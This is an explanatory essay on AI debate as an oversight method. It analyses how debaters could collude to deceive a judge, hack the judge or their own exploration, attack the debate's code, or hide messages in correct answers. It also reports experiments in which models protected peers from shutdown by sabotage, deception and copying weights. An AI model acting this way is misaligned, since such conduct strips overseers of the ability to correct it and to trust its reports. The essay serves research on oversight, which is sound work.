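# Whether AI debate can police itself, and the problem of an overseer that relies on the system it oversees

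## What is AI debate, and what would it mean for it to police itself?

AI debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. It belongs to scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their overseer. Researchers also use the word "debate" for a different procedure, in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether there is a judge who has to decide which claim is correct.

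Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so debate polices answers by design. To police itself, it would also have to catch flaws in its own setup, such as a judge with weaknesses that a debater can exploit, payoffs that reward the wrong conduct, or errors in the code. The systems best placed to notice these flaws may be the two debaters, which are often copies of one model.

### Why use an AI to check an AI?

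Irving and colleagues begin by ordering tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and a machine can learn them by imitation. A person cannot perform some harder tasks but can recognise when a machine does them well, such as making a robot with an unfamiliar body do a backflip. In still harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the person to find unaided. A second system could point out a flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real, so someone has to look for flaws in the criticism, and then in the criticism of that criticism. Continuing this process leads naturally to debate. OpenAI's 2018 post announcing the proposal compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

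Human review already falls short on work that people can in principle understand. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing AI coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but missed silent defects because the checks they chose could not reveal them. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied considerably.

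Some work is harder still to review. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement errs systematically. One such task is deciding, from a large body of experiments, whether a new model covertly pursues aims of its own. Work can also be too long for anyone to read at the speed training requires. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton), a blog post from Google DeepMind, notes that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

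### The debate game

In its simplest form the game of Irving and colleagues has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

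The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to favour the debater who made the most useful true statement. Nobody assigns a debater to the wrong side. Debate is mainly a training method, so once training is over, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer.

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or the weather in February, because each debater pursues only the line of argument that most damages the opponent's case. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through,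 she has conceded that Alaska was a bad answer, and she loses.

Short debates can therefore replace very long arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can watch a second copy of the program play against it and count the score at the end. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, debate lets a judge settle questions far harder than it could settle alone, though they offer the proof only as an analogy for human judges.

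The proposal depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question, and their own test was small. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, one arguing for the true label and one for a false label, and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that could see nothing else. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to a false label in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the games. But neither program could lie about a pixel, whereas a liar in a conversation can make false statements.

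Truth seems to have a smaller advantage when people judge debates in ordinary language. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with one copy assigned to the false side. Human judges chose the true statement from a pair 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. The first figure is below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. A single adviser arguing for one answer brought no improvement, and debate had mixed results with weaker AI judges.

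The argument that training should lead to honesty comes from game theory. The debate is zero-sum, meaning that whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, so the two gain nothing by cooperating against the judge. The debate is at equilibrium when neither debater can do better by changing its strategy alone. Suppose the judge can correctly rank any two destinations. If Alice names the second-best place, Bob names the best one and wins, so Alice does better to name the best place at the start. Irving and colleagues hope that the same logic holds generally, and that if refuting lies is easier than telling them, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium.

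Self-play is the way to reach that state. A model plays against copies of itself, so every improvement on one side makes the task harder for the other. Programs learned to play Go this way, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should settle on the best strategies. They describe how both debaters might become honest and, without practice, forget how to expose lies. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

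### The parts of the architecture

The architecture of a debate is everything that defines the game. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) built a working example, described in a research paper with the same title as Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post. They trained a model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (the "RLAIF" of the title), in which an AI judge supplies the reward.

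| Part | The 2018 proposal | The 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Two agents, each free to choose its answer | One model in two roles: Alice solves the problem, Bob criticises the solution |
| Judge | A human, or a model that predicts the human's verdict | A weaker language model that stays fixed during training |
| Rules | Alternating short statements up to a limit | One solution and one critique, with a rebuttal in some runs; critiques of at most 50, 100 or 150 words |
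| Payoffs | Zero-sum | Alice receives *r*, the share of eight judge votes in her favour; Bob receives 1 − *r* |
| Training procedure | Self-play | Self-play, with both roles updating the same model |
| Code | The program that runs the game | The same, including the checks that penalise long critiques and badly formatted answers |

If Alice gets six of the eight votes, her payoff is 0.75 and her opponent's is 0.25. The payoffs add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change the equilibria.

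The judge has changed most since 2018. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested even then training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. Humans would judge some of the same debates to measure how well the model agreed with them. The judge in the 2026 experiment is a weaker language model that does not imitate human judges. It represents a plausible future in which each generation of AI supervises the training of the next. Brown-Cohen and Kenton have people design the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol instead of grading the answers.

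### What a debater might police

The game rewards a debater for catching a false answer, and the 2026 experiment's results are somewhat encouraging. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice alone against the judge, her accuracy improved at first and then fell, while her rewards kept rising. This is reward hacking: a model gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. With Bob as critic, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and stayed near its peak. The researchers could measure accuracy because the mathematics problems had known answers, which they kept out of the debate training.

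A debater might also police its opponent's conduct towards the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine an advanced system that tries to talk a human judge into doing something dangerous. Their defence is to keep statements short, so that the manipulation takes several turns and the opponent can win by pointing it out. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested milder manipulation in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They wrote debates about detective stories and gave one side extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or a deliberately planted early impression. Across 369 participants, these changes moved verdicts towards the manipulating side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers used only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure reflects selected cases. They also left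 the opponent's statements unchanged when they added the manipulation, so the opponent had no chance to point it out. The experiment is therefore better evidence that judges need protection from manipulation than that a debater would fail to provide it.

A fault in the architecture is a harder case. Irving and colleagues mention a debater that breaks into the code and changes the game so that both sides win forever. A less dramatic fault has already occurred in the form of judge hacking, a kind of reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues report that in early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Even with a limit, Bob resorted to bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge find a catastrophic flaw.

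The researchers, not the debaters, dealt with the judge's bias, by studying the training runs and adding the word limit. Bob had no reason to report the bias, since he was winning because of it. Alice had a reason, but in the basic version of the game she has no turn after the critique. Even if she had been able to complain, the judge could only have awarded her the round, which would not have corrected its bias.

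### Shared blind spots, shared incentives and the reliance problem

Debaters might fail to catch such faults for two reasons. The first is that neither of them sees the fault. Suppose that the passport office has suspended its expedited service, but both debaters learned from older documents that it takes two weeks. Alice will let Bob's reply stand, however hard she tries to win. Self-play makes this kind of shared blind spot more likely. Irving and colleagues want debaters of equal strength, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. They make the debaters equal by giving both the same weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, but this also gives both the same gaps in knowledge. Bowkis and colleagues list shared weights, data and training among the reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be more correlated than errors in human research.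 They infer this from how the systems are made, rather than from measurements.

The other danger is that a debater sees the fault and keeps quiet. If Alice knows about the suspension, she gains by mentioning it because the payoffs are zero-sum, so this danger is small on ordinary questions as long as both sides want to win. It grows when a debater benefits from the fault, as Bob did, or when both debaters care about something other than winning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win, and that systems that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training before models reach that point.

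Better payoffs don't help a debater that lacks the knowledge to find a fault, and more knowledge doesn't help one that prefers to stay silent about it. In both cases the judge sees a transcript in which no one mentions the fault, and a debate without any fault can produce the same transcript.

The reliance problem is that when an overseer cannot evaluate the work alone, its verdict is only as good as the help it gets from the system under review. Good results can hide this problem. In earlier experiments, people who consulted a language model answered difficult factual questions better than either people or the model alone, which looks like successful oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and suggest a simpler explanation, that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model.

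Suppose, for illustration, that a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions, and that the model is right on 75% of any group of them. The person alone scores 70% by guessing on the rest, and the model alone scores 75%. If the person defers to the model whenever they are in doubt, they score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75, or 85%. This beats both scores, even though the person hasn't examined any of the model's arguments. As the questions get harder, the 40% shrinks towards zero, and the joint score falls towards whatever the model scores alone.

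In theory, debate addresses this problem because the judge does not have to believe either debater, only to check the last small point on which they disagree. It is an open question whether judges do this in practice. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a report on experiments with code and logic problems, recommends testing two things before anyone uses debate to supply rewards on a new kind of task. The first is whether the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the second is whether the judge verifies a critique or accepts it as testimony. Measuring the critic's advantage requires ground truth, meaning correct answers from a source that does not depend on the systems under test, so the debaters cannot supply it.

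## What stops two debaters from cooperating against the judge?

A judge who depends on the debaters for information is most vulnerable when both withhold the same thing. The standard reason for not expecting this is that the payoffs are zero-sum, so the debaters have nothing to gain from a deal.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, formally model debate as a zero-sum game in which two debaters choose answers simultaneously and then take turns arguing. By a standard theorem, each player in such a game has the same expected payoff at every equilibrium. Neither debater would therefore gain if they moved together from an honest equilibrium to a dishonest one.

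Repetition doesn't change this, although players in many other repeated games learn to trade favours. Suppose that a lie wins unless the opponent exposes it, that a win is worth 1 point, and that Bob overlooks Alice's lie on Monday so that she will overlook his on Tuesday. He gets 0 and then 1. If he instead exposes her on Monday and tells the truth on Tuesday, he gets 1 and then, against an equally strong and honest opponent, 0.5 on average. Alice can't punish him for breaking the bargain, because he has told no lie for her to expose. Irving and colleagues make the more general point that debaters may remember past debates, but they gain nothing by linking them that they couldn't get by treating each one as a separate game.

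All of this assumes that the payoffs really do add up to a fixed total, and that the debaters care about nothing else.

### Payoffs that reward silence

A well-meant change to the rules can break the first assumption. Irving and colleagues admit that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds close to training it to deceive. They reject the friendlier alternative of rewarding both debaters whenever both act honestly, because nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance. In practice the judge would reward debaters who appear honest, and two debaters can appear honest by telling lies that agree with each other. Bob, who gains under the original rules by finding the flaw in Alice's story, would then lose his own bonus by mentioning it.

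Kovařík and Carey call this kind of temptation "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me", and give two examples of payoffs that create it. One is a reward for both debaters if both answers seem good. The other is a penalty for both if the debate is inconclusive, which a designer might introduce to discourage stalling. Suppose Alice notices a subtle error in Bob's answer and expects that explaining it will leave the judge undecided. Under zero-sum payoffs, an undecided judge leaves her no worse off than a draw would, but with the penalty she may do better to let the error pass.

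They also consider holding a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly in the first, but warn that it may be even harder to judge than the original question. If the same two debaters conduct it, they can also keep quiet again. Another countermeasure is testing whether the exchange improved a person's score on an exam on the subject. This check happens outside the debate, but someone has to write an exam whose answers are known.

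Designers can adjust the payoffs without giving the debaters a common interest. Irving and colleagues worry that a debater who expects to lose an all-or-nothing contest may gamble on misleading arguments. They suggest that the judge could give Alice any score between −1 and 1 and give Bob the negative of it. Alice would then be worse off taking a gamble that lowered her average result, and the two scores would still add up to zero.

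### When the debaters want more than to win

The second assumption fails if a debater also cares about what happens after the debate. A small example with illustrative numbers shows how much the debater would have to care.

Suppose both debaters know that their answers rest on the same falsehood. If only one exposes it, that debater wins and receives a reward of 1, while the other receives 0. If both expose it, or neither does, the judge has no reason to prefer either side and each receives 0.5. Suppose also that each debater values the falsehood staying unexposed at *v*, in the same units as these rewards.

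| | Bob stays silent | Bob exposes the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays silent | Each gets 0.5 + *v* | Alice gets 0, Bob gets 1 |
| Alice exposes the falsehood | Alice gets 1, Bob gets 0 | Each gets 0.5 |

When *v* is zero, the payoffs in every cell add up to 1, and exposure is the better choice whatever the other debater does. When *v* is between 0 and 0.5, both debaters would prefer joint silence to joint exposure, but each does better still by breaking the silence alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma that works in the judge's favour. Silence holds only if *v* exceeds 0.5, because only then is 0.5 + *v* greater than 1.

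Even then, Alice has to trust Bob. If she puts the probability of his silence at *p*, her own silence is worth *p*(0.5 + *v*) on average and exposure is worth 0.5 + 0.5*p*. Silence is better when *p* × *v* is greater than 0.5, so she must be more than 83% sure that Bob will stay silent if *v* is 0.6, but only more than 25% sure if *v* is 2.

Copies of one model can trust each other more easily in this way, because a copy is easy to predict. Alice may even conclude that Bob, who runs on the same weights and faces the same choice, will decide whatever she decides. She can then ignore the two cells in which they act differently and compare only 0.5 + *v* with 0.5, so any positive *v* is enough for her to stay silent.

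Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, raise this sort of coordination as a risk among separate runs of a deployed system, not between debaters. They call it acausal because it needs no communication. In a debate where one copy proposes a solution and the other criticises it, the two copies face different choices, so the reasoning behind such coordination is less compelling.

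Whether *v* is above zero depends on what the copies want. They have the same goals, but if each wants to win the debate, only one can succeed. Both can get what they want if they want the same thing to happen in the world. It is hard to see what that would be on a question about passports, but easier to imagine when the falsehood concerns the models themselves. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) lists reasons why a misaligned model might interfere with its own training, such as concealing a dangerous capability to avoid shutdown, or protecting its present values from modification. If two copies debate whether their model has a dangerous capability, either of these would give both the same reason to mislead the judge.

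A developer could try to outweigh this interest by raising the reward for winning. If the reward were 10 for exposure and 5 for a draw, the threshold for *v* would rise from 0.5 to 5. But this helps only if the debater wants the larger reward that much more, which is the point in doubt.

### Would training remove the temptation?

A good reply to all this is that *v* isn't part of the reward. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned more points, and a debater that breaks a joint silence earns 1 instead of 0.5.

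In GRPO, a common training method, the model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from the differences in reward. If the model stays silent in seven attempts and exposes the falsehood in one, the average reward is about 0.56. The attempt that exposes the falsehood scores well above this average, so the update makes exposure more likely. Over many debates, the model should come to expose falsehoods routinely, even if it started with a strong preference for silence.

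The reply depends on that one attempt. If all eight stay silent, all eight receive 0.5 and there is no difference to learn from. In reinforcement learning a model generates its own training data, so training can't reinforce a behaviour that the model never tries. Exploration hacking means deliberately using this fact to steer the outcome of training. In Jang and colleagues' definition, the model almost never produces the behaviour the developer wants on some of the training tasks, although it can.

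A developer would sometimes notice a model holding back, because it fails and its rewards stay flat. But a model can also earn high rewards while avoiding one kind of behaviour. In debate, it could win with ordinary objections and never raise the one that would expose a shared falsehood. The reward curve wouldn't show this, because in self-play the two sides' rewards always average 0.5, however many falsehoods they leave unchallenged.

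Buhl and colleagues build a safety case, a structured and evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a given setting, on the assumption that debaters learn to play well. Exploration hacking would undermine it. Their example is a debater that leaves good counterarguments unused because it doesn't want humans to know about them. They therefore ask for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models are not passing up high rewards, and offer six early ideas:

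- Train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, and use it to check whether the debater has run out of profitable options.
- Let a trusted model make many attempts at a task and keep the best. The improvement gives a lower bound on the exploration that a model should manage with more training.
- Use formal explanations of the model's internal workings to predict whether training has settled because the debaters reached equilibrium or because they failed to explore.
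- Examine the structure of the weights for signs that some additional training data would have an outsized effect on reward.
- Study models that researchers have deliberately built to hack their exploration, and use the results to argue that the model in question is unlikely to do so.
- Hold Alice's behaviour constant and train Bob further against her. If her reward doesn't fall much, this is evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking.

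The last idea needs only the debate itself, which makes it attractive but also weak against a pact between the debaters. If Bob also avoids exposing the falsehood, extra training does not change Alice's reward, and she passes the test. The trusted model in the second idea is not part of the pact, but it is likely to be weaker than the debaters and may never find the argument they are withholding.

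Buhl and colleagues write, "We do not currently know how to get robust exploration guarantees", and they strongly expect that a solution will need new techniques for looking inside models. They are still optimistic, partly because the task is fairly well defined. A developer would only have to show that a model isn't giving up substantial reward, without first settling what counts as scheming. Even a perfect guarantee would be of limited use if the judge rewarded the wrong answers, because more exploration would then lead the debaters further from the right ones. Buhl and colleagues also note that a model trained to simulate a human judge might collude with the system under training by misrepresenting human judgement. Zero-sum payoffs between the debaters don't rule that out, because the judge isn't a player.

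The following year, Jang and colleagues built the kind of models the fifth idea calls for. They fine-tuned language models to underperform deliberately on certain programming and biology tasks, then tried to restore the ability with reinforcement learning. On one set of programming problems, the original model passed about 65% of the tests. An altered model passed about 20% when a cue suggested a safety evaluation, and kept its full ability otherwise. Reinforcement learning restored the lightly altered models but did not improve the more thoroughly altered ones. Models that were only instructed to underperform all recovered much of their ability on these problems within 150 training steps.

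Other methods worked better against the resistant models. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the altered part of the weights temporarily improved their scores on the suppressed tasks, revealing that they had been holding back. Training on examples of good solutions quickly restored the ability. The researchers call these results "encouraging but expected", because the plan to underperform appeared in the models' written reasoning and because such narrow fine-tuning is easy to disturb. Training on good examples would also be hard to apply to debate. For the programming problems, the researchers took examples from a smaller model and kept the ones that performed well. In a debate about a question that nobody can check, they would have no comparable way to pick out the good arguments.

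These experiments show that a model can resist reinforcement learning once someone has trained it to. None of them involved debate, and they leave open whether debaters would start to resist by themselves. Jang and colleagues did find that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training, and do so more often when they discover this information in their surroundings than when their instructions supply it. The models could already devise such plans and were held back mostly by a low tendency to act on them.

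### Opening up the debaters

If the danger is that debaters stay silent, one response is to make secrets harder to keep. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. At each turn, Bob would see the activations that led to Alice's previous statements, and she would see his. The two debaters would in effect become one agent competing against itself. Training would treat the shared activations as fixed inputs, so that Alice couldn't learn to shape her thoughts to change Bob's actions.

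Irving and colleagues expect this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob may see that Alice is lying but still be unable to convince a judge who can't read activations. If both debaters make the same honest mistake, there is no lie for either of them to detect.

Sharing activations can help stop one debater from deceiving the other, but it does little to stop both from deceiving the judge together, because it doesn't change the payoffs of their pact. Bob already knew about the falsehood in the example above, and reading Alice's activations doesn't make exposing it more profitable. Sharing activations may even make silence safer. Alice's remaining reason to break the pact was her doubt that Bob would keep it, and if his earlier activations show that he intends to stay silent, *p* rises towards 1.

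Another design keeps two copies of one model and a human judge, but adds cross-examination and transparency tools. On his second turn, Bob can question a copy of Alice as she was on her first turn, and the judge reads the answers. That copy has no access to anything said since then, so it can't tailor its answers to rescue her later claims. Buhl and colleagues credit cross-examination with preventing debaters from defining the same term differently in different parts of an argument.

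Transparency tools are methods for working out what a model is doing from its internal activity. Bob can use them to examine earlier versions of Alice and win by showing the judge evidence that she is deceptive or otherwise dangerous. Bob would have to learn how to inspect another model, what bad behaviour to look for, and that inspection wins debates. Learning to catch deception seems to require examples of deceptive models, which the developer is trying not to create. The design also forces the second debater to defend its second-best answer, and so to make arguments it doesn't believe. A rule against deceptive thinking would have to distinguish this permitted insincerity from the dangerous kind.

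Both debaters could also leave the tools unused. As long as *v* exceeds 0.5 and each trusts the other, Bob has no more reason to present evidence from Alice's internals than to expose the falsehood in words. The tools help against a pact only if someone outside it uses them, or if they can show that the debaters have no reason to form one. A debater that cares only about the current debate, which researchers call myopic, would have no such reason. It would place no value on what a falsehood achieves afterwards, so its *v* would be zero. Myopia might also address the problem of permitted insincerity, but it could be hard to enforce.

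### Do models report or protect each other?

The example leaves open whether *v* is above zero for real models. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that it might be. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether AI models protect other models from being shut down when nobody has asked them to. In the scenarios that Toback (2026) outlines in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, carrying out an order would mean the end of another AI. In one, a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. The models learned about their past interactions with the other AI.

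All eight models in the study, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect the other model at least some of the time. They introduced errors into their answers, interfered with the shutdown process, pretended to comply, or tried to copy the other model's weights elsewhere. The highest rate was 99%. Models protected cooperative peers more, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. This result is the most relevant to debate, where the other model is an opponent.

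The researchers don't know why this happens. Fortune (2026) quotes them suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The models may also be reproducing patterns from human writing, in which people protect those they care about. Any of these would produce *v* without a long-term plan. A debater might keep quiet simply because exposing its opponent would get the opponent shut down or retrained.

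Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists score inflation as one of the ways models protect each other. Of these, it is the closest to a failure of oversight, because a checker that inflates another model's score is doing the opposite of its job.

However, there is some evidence that one model can provide useful information about another. Jang and colleagues asked an outside model, GPT-5-mini, to rate how suspicious the answers of their altered models looked. Its ratings reliably separated models that were holding back from smaller models that lacked the ability, and were only slightly less reliable when its instructions gave minimal guidance. But GPT-5-mini was judging models from a different developer, and it was asked only to give a rating, not to decide what should happen to another system.

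Neither result shows how two debaters would behave. The shutdown experiments didn't reward a model for turning in the other system, so they can't show whether a reward would overcome its reluctance. They also used invented scenarios, and a model may act differently when it thinks a scenario is fictional. A debate experiment could measure *v* more directly. Researchers could tell a debater that exposing its opponent's error will win the round but lead to the opponent's retraining, then increase the reward for winning until the debater exposes the error. The extra reward needed would be an estimate of *v*.

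## Can a debater report an attack on the debate itself?

When two debaters keep quiet about a false answer, the judge, the code and the payoffs stay as designed, and either debater can still win by speaking up. An attack on the debate can change any of these, and so can also change the opponent's reasons for speaking up.

Irving and colleagues propose that Bob should report Alice and win the game if she tries to manipulate the judge or rewrite the code so that both sides always win. They also suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that an opponent exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. That instruction could also cover attacks on the debate itself.

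They admit this leaves an "uneasy dichotomy". A debate is safer if both debaters stay honest throughout training, and it is also safer if it can correct a sudden, large departure from honesty. But a debate that is safe only because nobody has attacked it probably can't withstand an attack. If Alice never tries to manipulate the judge, Bob may forget how to expose manipulation, just as honest debaters may forget how to expose lies. Developers could keep Bob in practice by staging attacks in a sealed copy of the system, but they would then have to train an Alice who is good at attacking.

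### What a report needs

Bob has to notice the attack before it takes effect. When the judge is the target, short statements give him time to do so. Irving and colleagues have a similar idea for answers too long to show in full, such as a hundred-page document. The debaters reveal only small parts of the answer, so one debater can warn the judge about the answer while most of it is still hidden. An attack through the code may leave no trace in the statements, and Bob would need access to the program's files or to Alice's activations to see it. If one side always speaks last, nobody can answer an attack in the final message.

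The judge then has to tell a real report from a false one. A debater who is losing has a reason to make false accusations, especially if the judge responds by refusing to read anything more from the accused. Suppose any accusation of manipulation stops the debate, and the accuser then wins with a fixed probability *a*. If *a* is above 0.5, a debater does better by accusing at once than by playing an ordinary game against an equal, so both debaters rush to accuse. If *a* is below 0.5, Alice does better by attacking than by arguing, because she wins with probability 1 − *a* even when Bob catches her. If *a* is exactly 0.5, Alice has the same chance of winning when she is caught as in an ordinary game, and any debater who has fallen behind can get back to even odds by making an accusation.

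No fixed value works, so the judge has to examine the accusation and so keep reading messages that may be manipulative. This requires a judge that is harder to manipulate than those in current experiments. Critics have already exploited the weaknesses of AI judges, and Kenton and colleagues list making judges harder to hack as future work. If the accusation concerns the code, the judge also needs evidence from outside the transcript, such as a log that Alice couldn't have altered.

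Bob gains nothing from even a timely and well-founded report unless the system rewards him for it. His reward depends on the judge's verdict, the program that records it and the training procedure that updates his weights. If Alice controls any of these, she can cancel the reward or offer him a larger one.

In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues describe a case in which a report might work. A coding agent finds a flaw in the configuration of its environment and uses it to rewrite the tests that check its work. A critic could point to the altered file, and a judge could compare it with the original. If the reward came from the debate rather than the tests, the critic would still receive it. They hope debate can catch such behaviour but have not yet tested this. The agent in their example does not tamper with the debate itself. If the same flaw let it edit the record of verdicts, it could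 take away the critic's reward as well.

### When silence pays better

Bob has a reason to object because the payoffs are zero-sum, but those payoffs are part of the program under attack. He will want to report Alice if she changes the program so that only she wins, but he loses this reason to report her if she changes it so that they both win.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Bob expects to play *T* games against an equal opponent, and an ordinary game is worth 0.5 to him on average. In the first game, he notices that Alice is preparing an attack that would make both sides win. If he reports her, he earns 1 for that game and plays the other *T* − 1 games as usual, for a total of

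1 + (*T* − 1)/2 = (*T* + 1)/2.

If he stays silent, the attack succeeds with probability *q* and then pays him 1 in every game. If it fails, he gets his usual 0.5 per game. On average, silence is worth

*qT* + (1 − *q*)*T*/2 = (1 + *q*)*T*/2.

A debater does better by staying silent about an attack when its chance of success, *q*, exceeds 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of games. Over 100 games, that threshold is 1%. Reporting is worth 50.5 points, while silence is worth 55 if the attack has a 10% chance of success.

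A larger bonus for reporting may not help, because whoever controls the scoring can match any bonus. For example, if a successful report earns 10 points instead of 1, but the attack can also make every game yield 10 points, the threshold is still exactly 1/*T*.

This is consistent with the claim by Irving and colleagues that repeating a zero-sum game doesn't change the best way to play it, because their claim assumes that the payoffs stay fixed. In an ordinary game Alice and Bob divide one point between them, so over 100 games they divide 100 points however they play. After a successful attack they would have 200. If a debater can change the payoffs, the game is no longer zero-sum, and both debaters can gain by cooperating.

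The threshold also depends on how much Bob cares about later games. If play continues indefinitely and he values each game at a fraction *δ* of the one before, silence is better when *q* exceeds 1 − *δ*. This threshold is 1% if *δ* is 0.99 and 50% if *δ* is 0.5. If he cares only about the current game, *T* is 1. Silence is then worth (1 + *q*)/2 and reporting is worth 1, so he never gains by staying silent.

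A myopic debater would therefore report the attack, which is another reason to want debaters to be myopic. *the ai debate debate*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, also treats the danger as dependent on horizon length. If developers could reliably find a horizon at which running debate didn't threaten human survival, they could try different ways of judging until one worked or they gave up.

Another way to shorten the horizon is to use a separate pair of agents for each step of a debate and score each pair on its own statements. Irving and colleagues describe this variant because it gives no agent a motive to defend an earlier agent's lie. It would also give each Bob only one chance to earn anything. But the judge would have to score statements mid-debate, which may be much harder than picking an overall winner.

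Scoring agents on single games or steps doesn't determine what they come to value. Bob may have learned from single-game rewards and still care about what happens after the game. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned action, so we can't safely assume that one agent will always oppose another's misconduct.

### The first attack that succeeds

Irving and colleagues hope that early attacks will be easy to spot. An agent learning to manipulate the judge might start to win every time it spoke first, and researchers watching the results could step in. Irving and colleagues concede that this doesn't cover a "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned agent's first successful attack lets it escape.

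Debate can tolerate occasional failures on ordinary questions, because an unexposed lie results in only one wrong answer and training continues. But a successful attack may end training. If Bob stops each attempt with 99% probability, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%.

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on correcting errors after they happen. It covers an AI agent that does research in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They also hold debates about the agent's answers and actions and regularly retrain it on the results. Correcting errors afterwards is enough if the setting is low-stakes, meaning that the agent can do only a little damage between rounds of retraining. But the claim that the setting is low-stakes holds only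 "assuming sufficient security in the environment implementation", which debate is not meant to provide.

Buhl and colleagues recognise that the agent might disable its own retraining or interfere with the reset, and say that developers may need evidence that it won't. They also mention gradient hacking, in which a model steers its own training by using knowledge of how training will change it. They think it is reasonable to assume that the system in their example can't do this, because it is only slightly superhuman.

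For more dangerous settings, they hope to apply similar methods to an agent's candidate actions before it takes them. Bob could then object to an attack in advance. This would help if Alice had to submit the attack for approval like any other action, but not if she could carry it out through her messages in the debate.

### Faults that break no rule

Some faults break no rule, so nobody has a reason to object. Many sound arguments can support the same correct answer, and a debater can choose among them to pursue its own aim without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this freedom to choose mathematically.

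Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is. She also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody has asked about the cause. She can prove her case with evidence that also points towards poor maintenance, and leave out equally good evidence that doesn't. Bob can't win by objecting, since the bridge is unsafe and everything Alice has said is true.

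In their framework, a debater has a task objective Φ, here winning, and a latent objective Ψ, which is any other effect it wants the exchange to have. A strategy is admissible if its expected Φ reaches some acceptable level γ. The threat is that the debater will choose the admissible strategy that maximises Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight it gives to the latent objective. Zero-sum payoffs make Alice's gain in Φ equal to Bob's loss, but they don't constrain Ψ in this way.

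In a search task, correct answers can carry a message. Suppose a program has to name any one of several marked entries in a list. It searches the second half of the list slightly more often when some hidden fact is true, and the first half slightly more often when it is false. Every answer is correct, but a reader who knows about this habit can use a single answer to guess whether the fact is true, with a better than even chance of being right.

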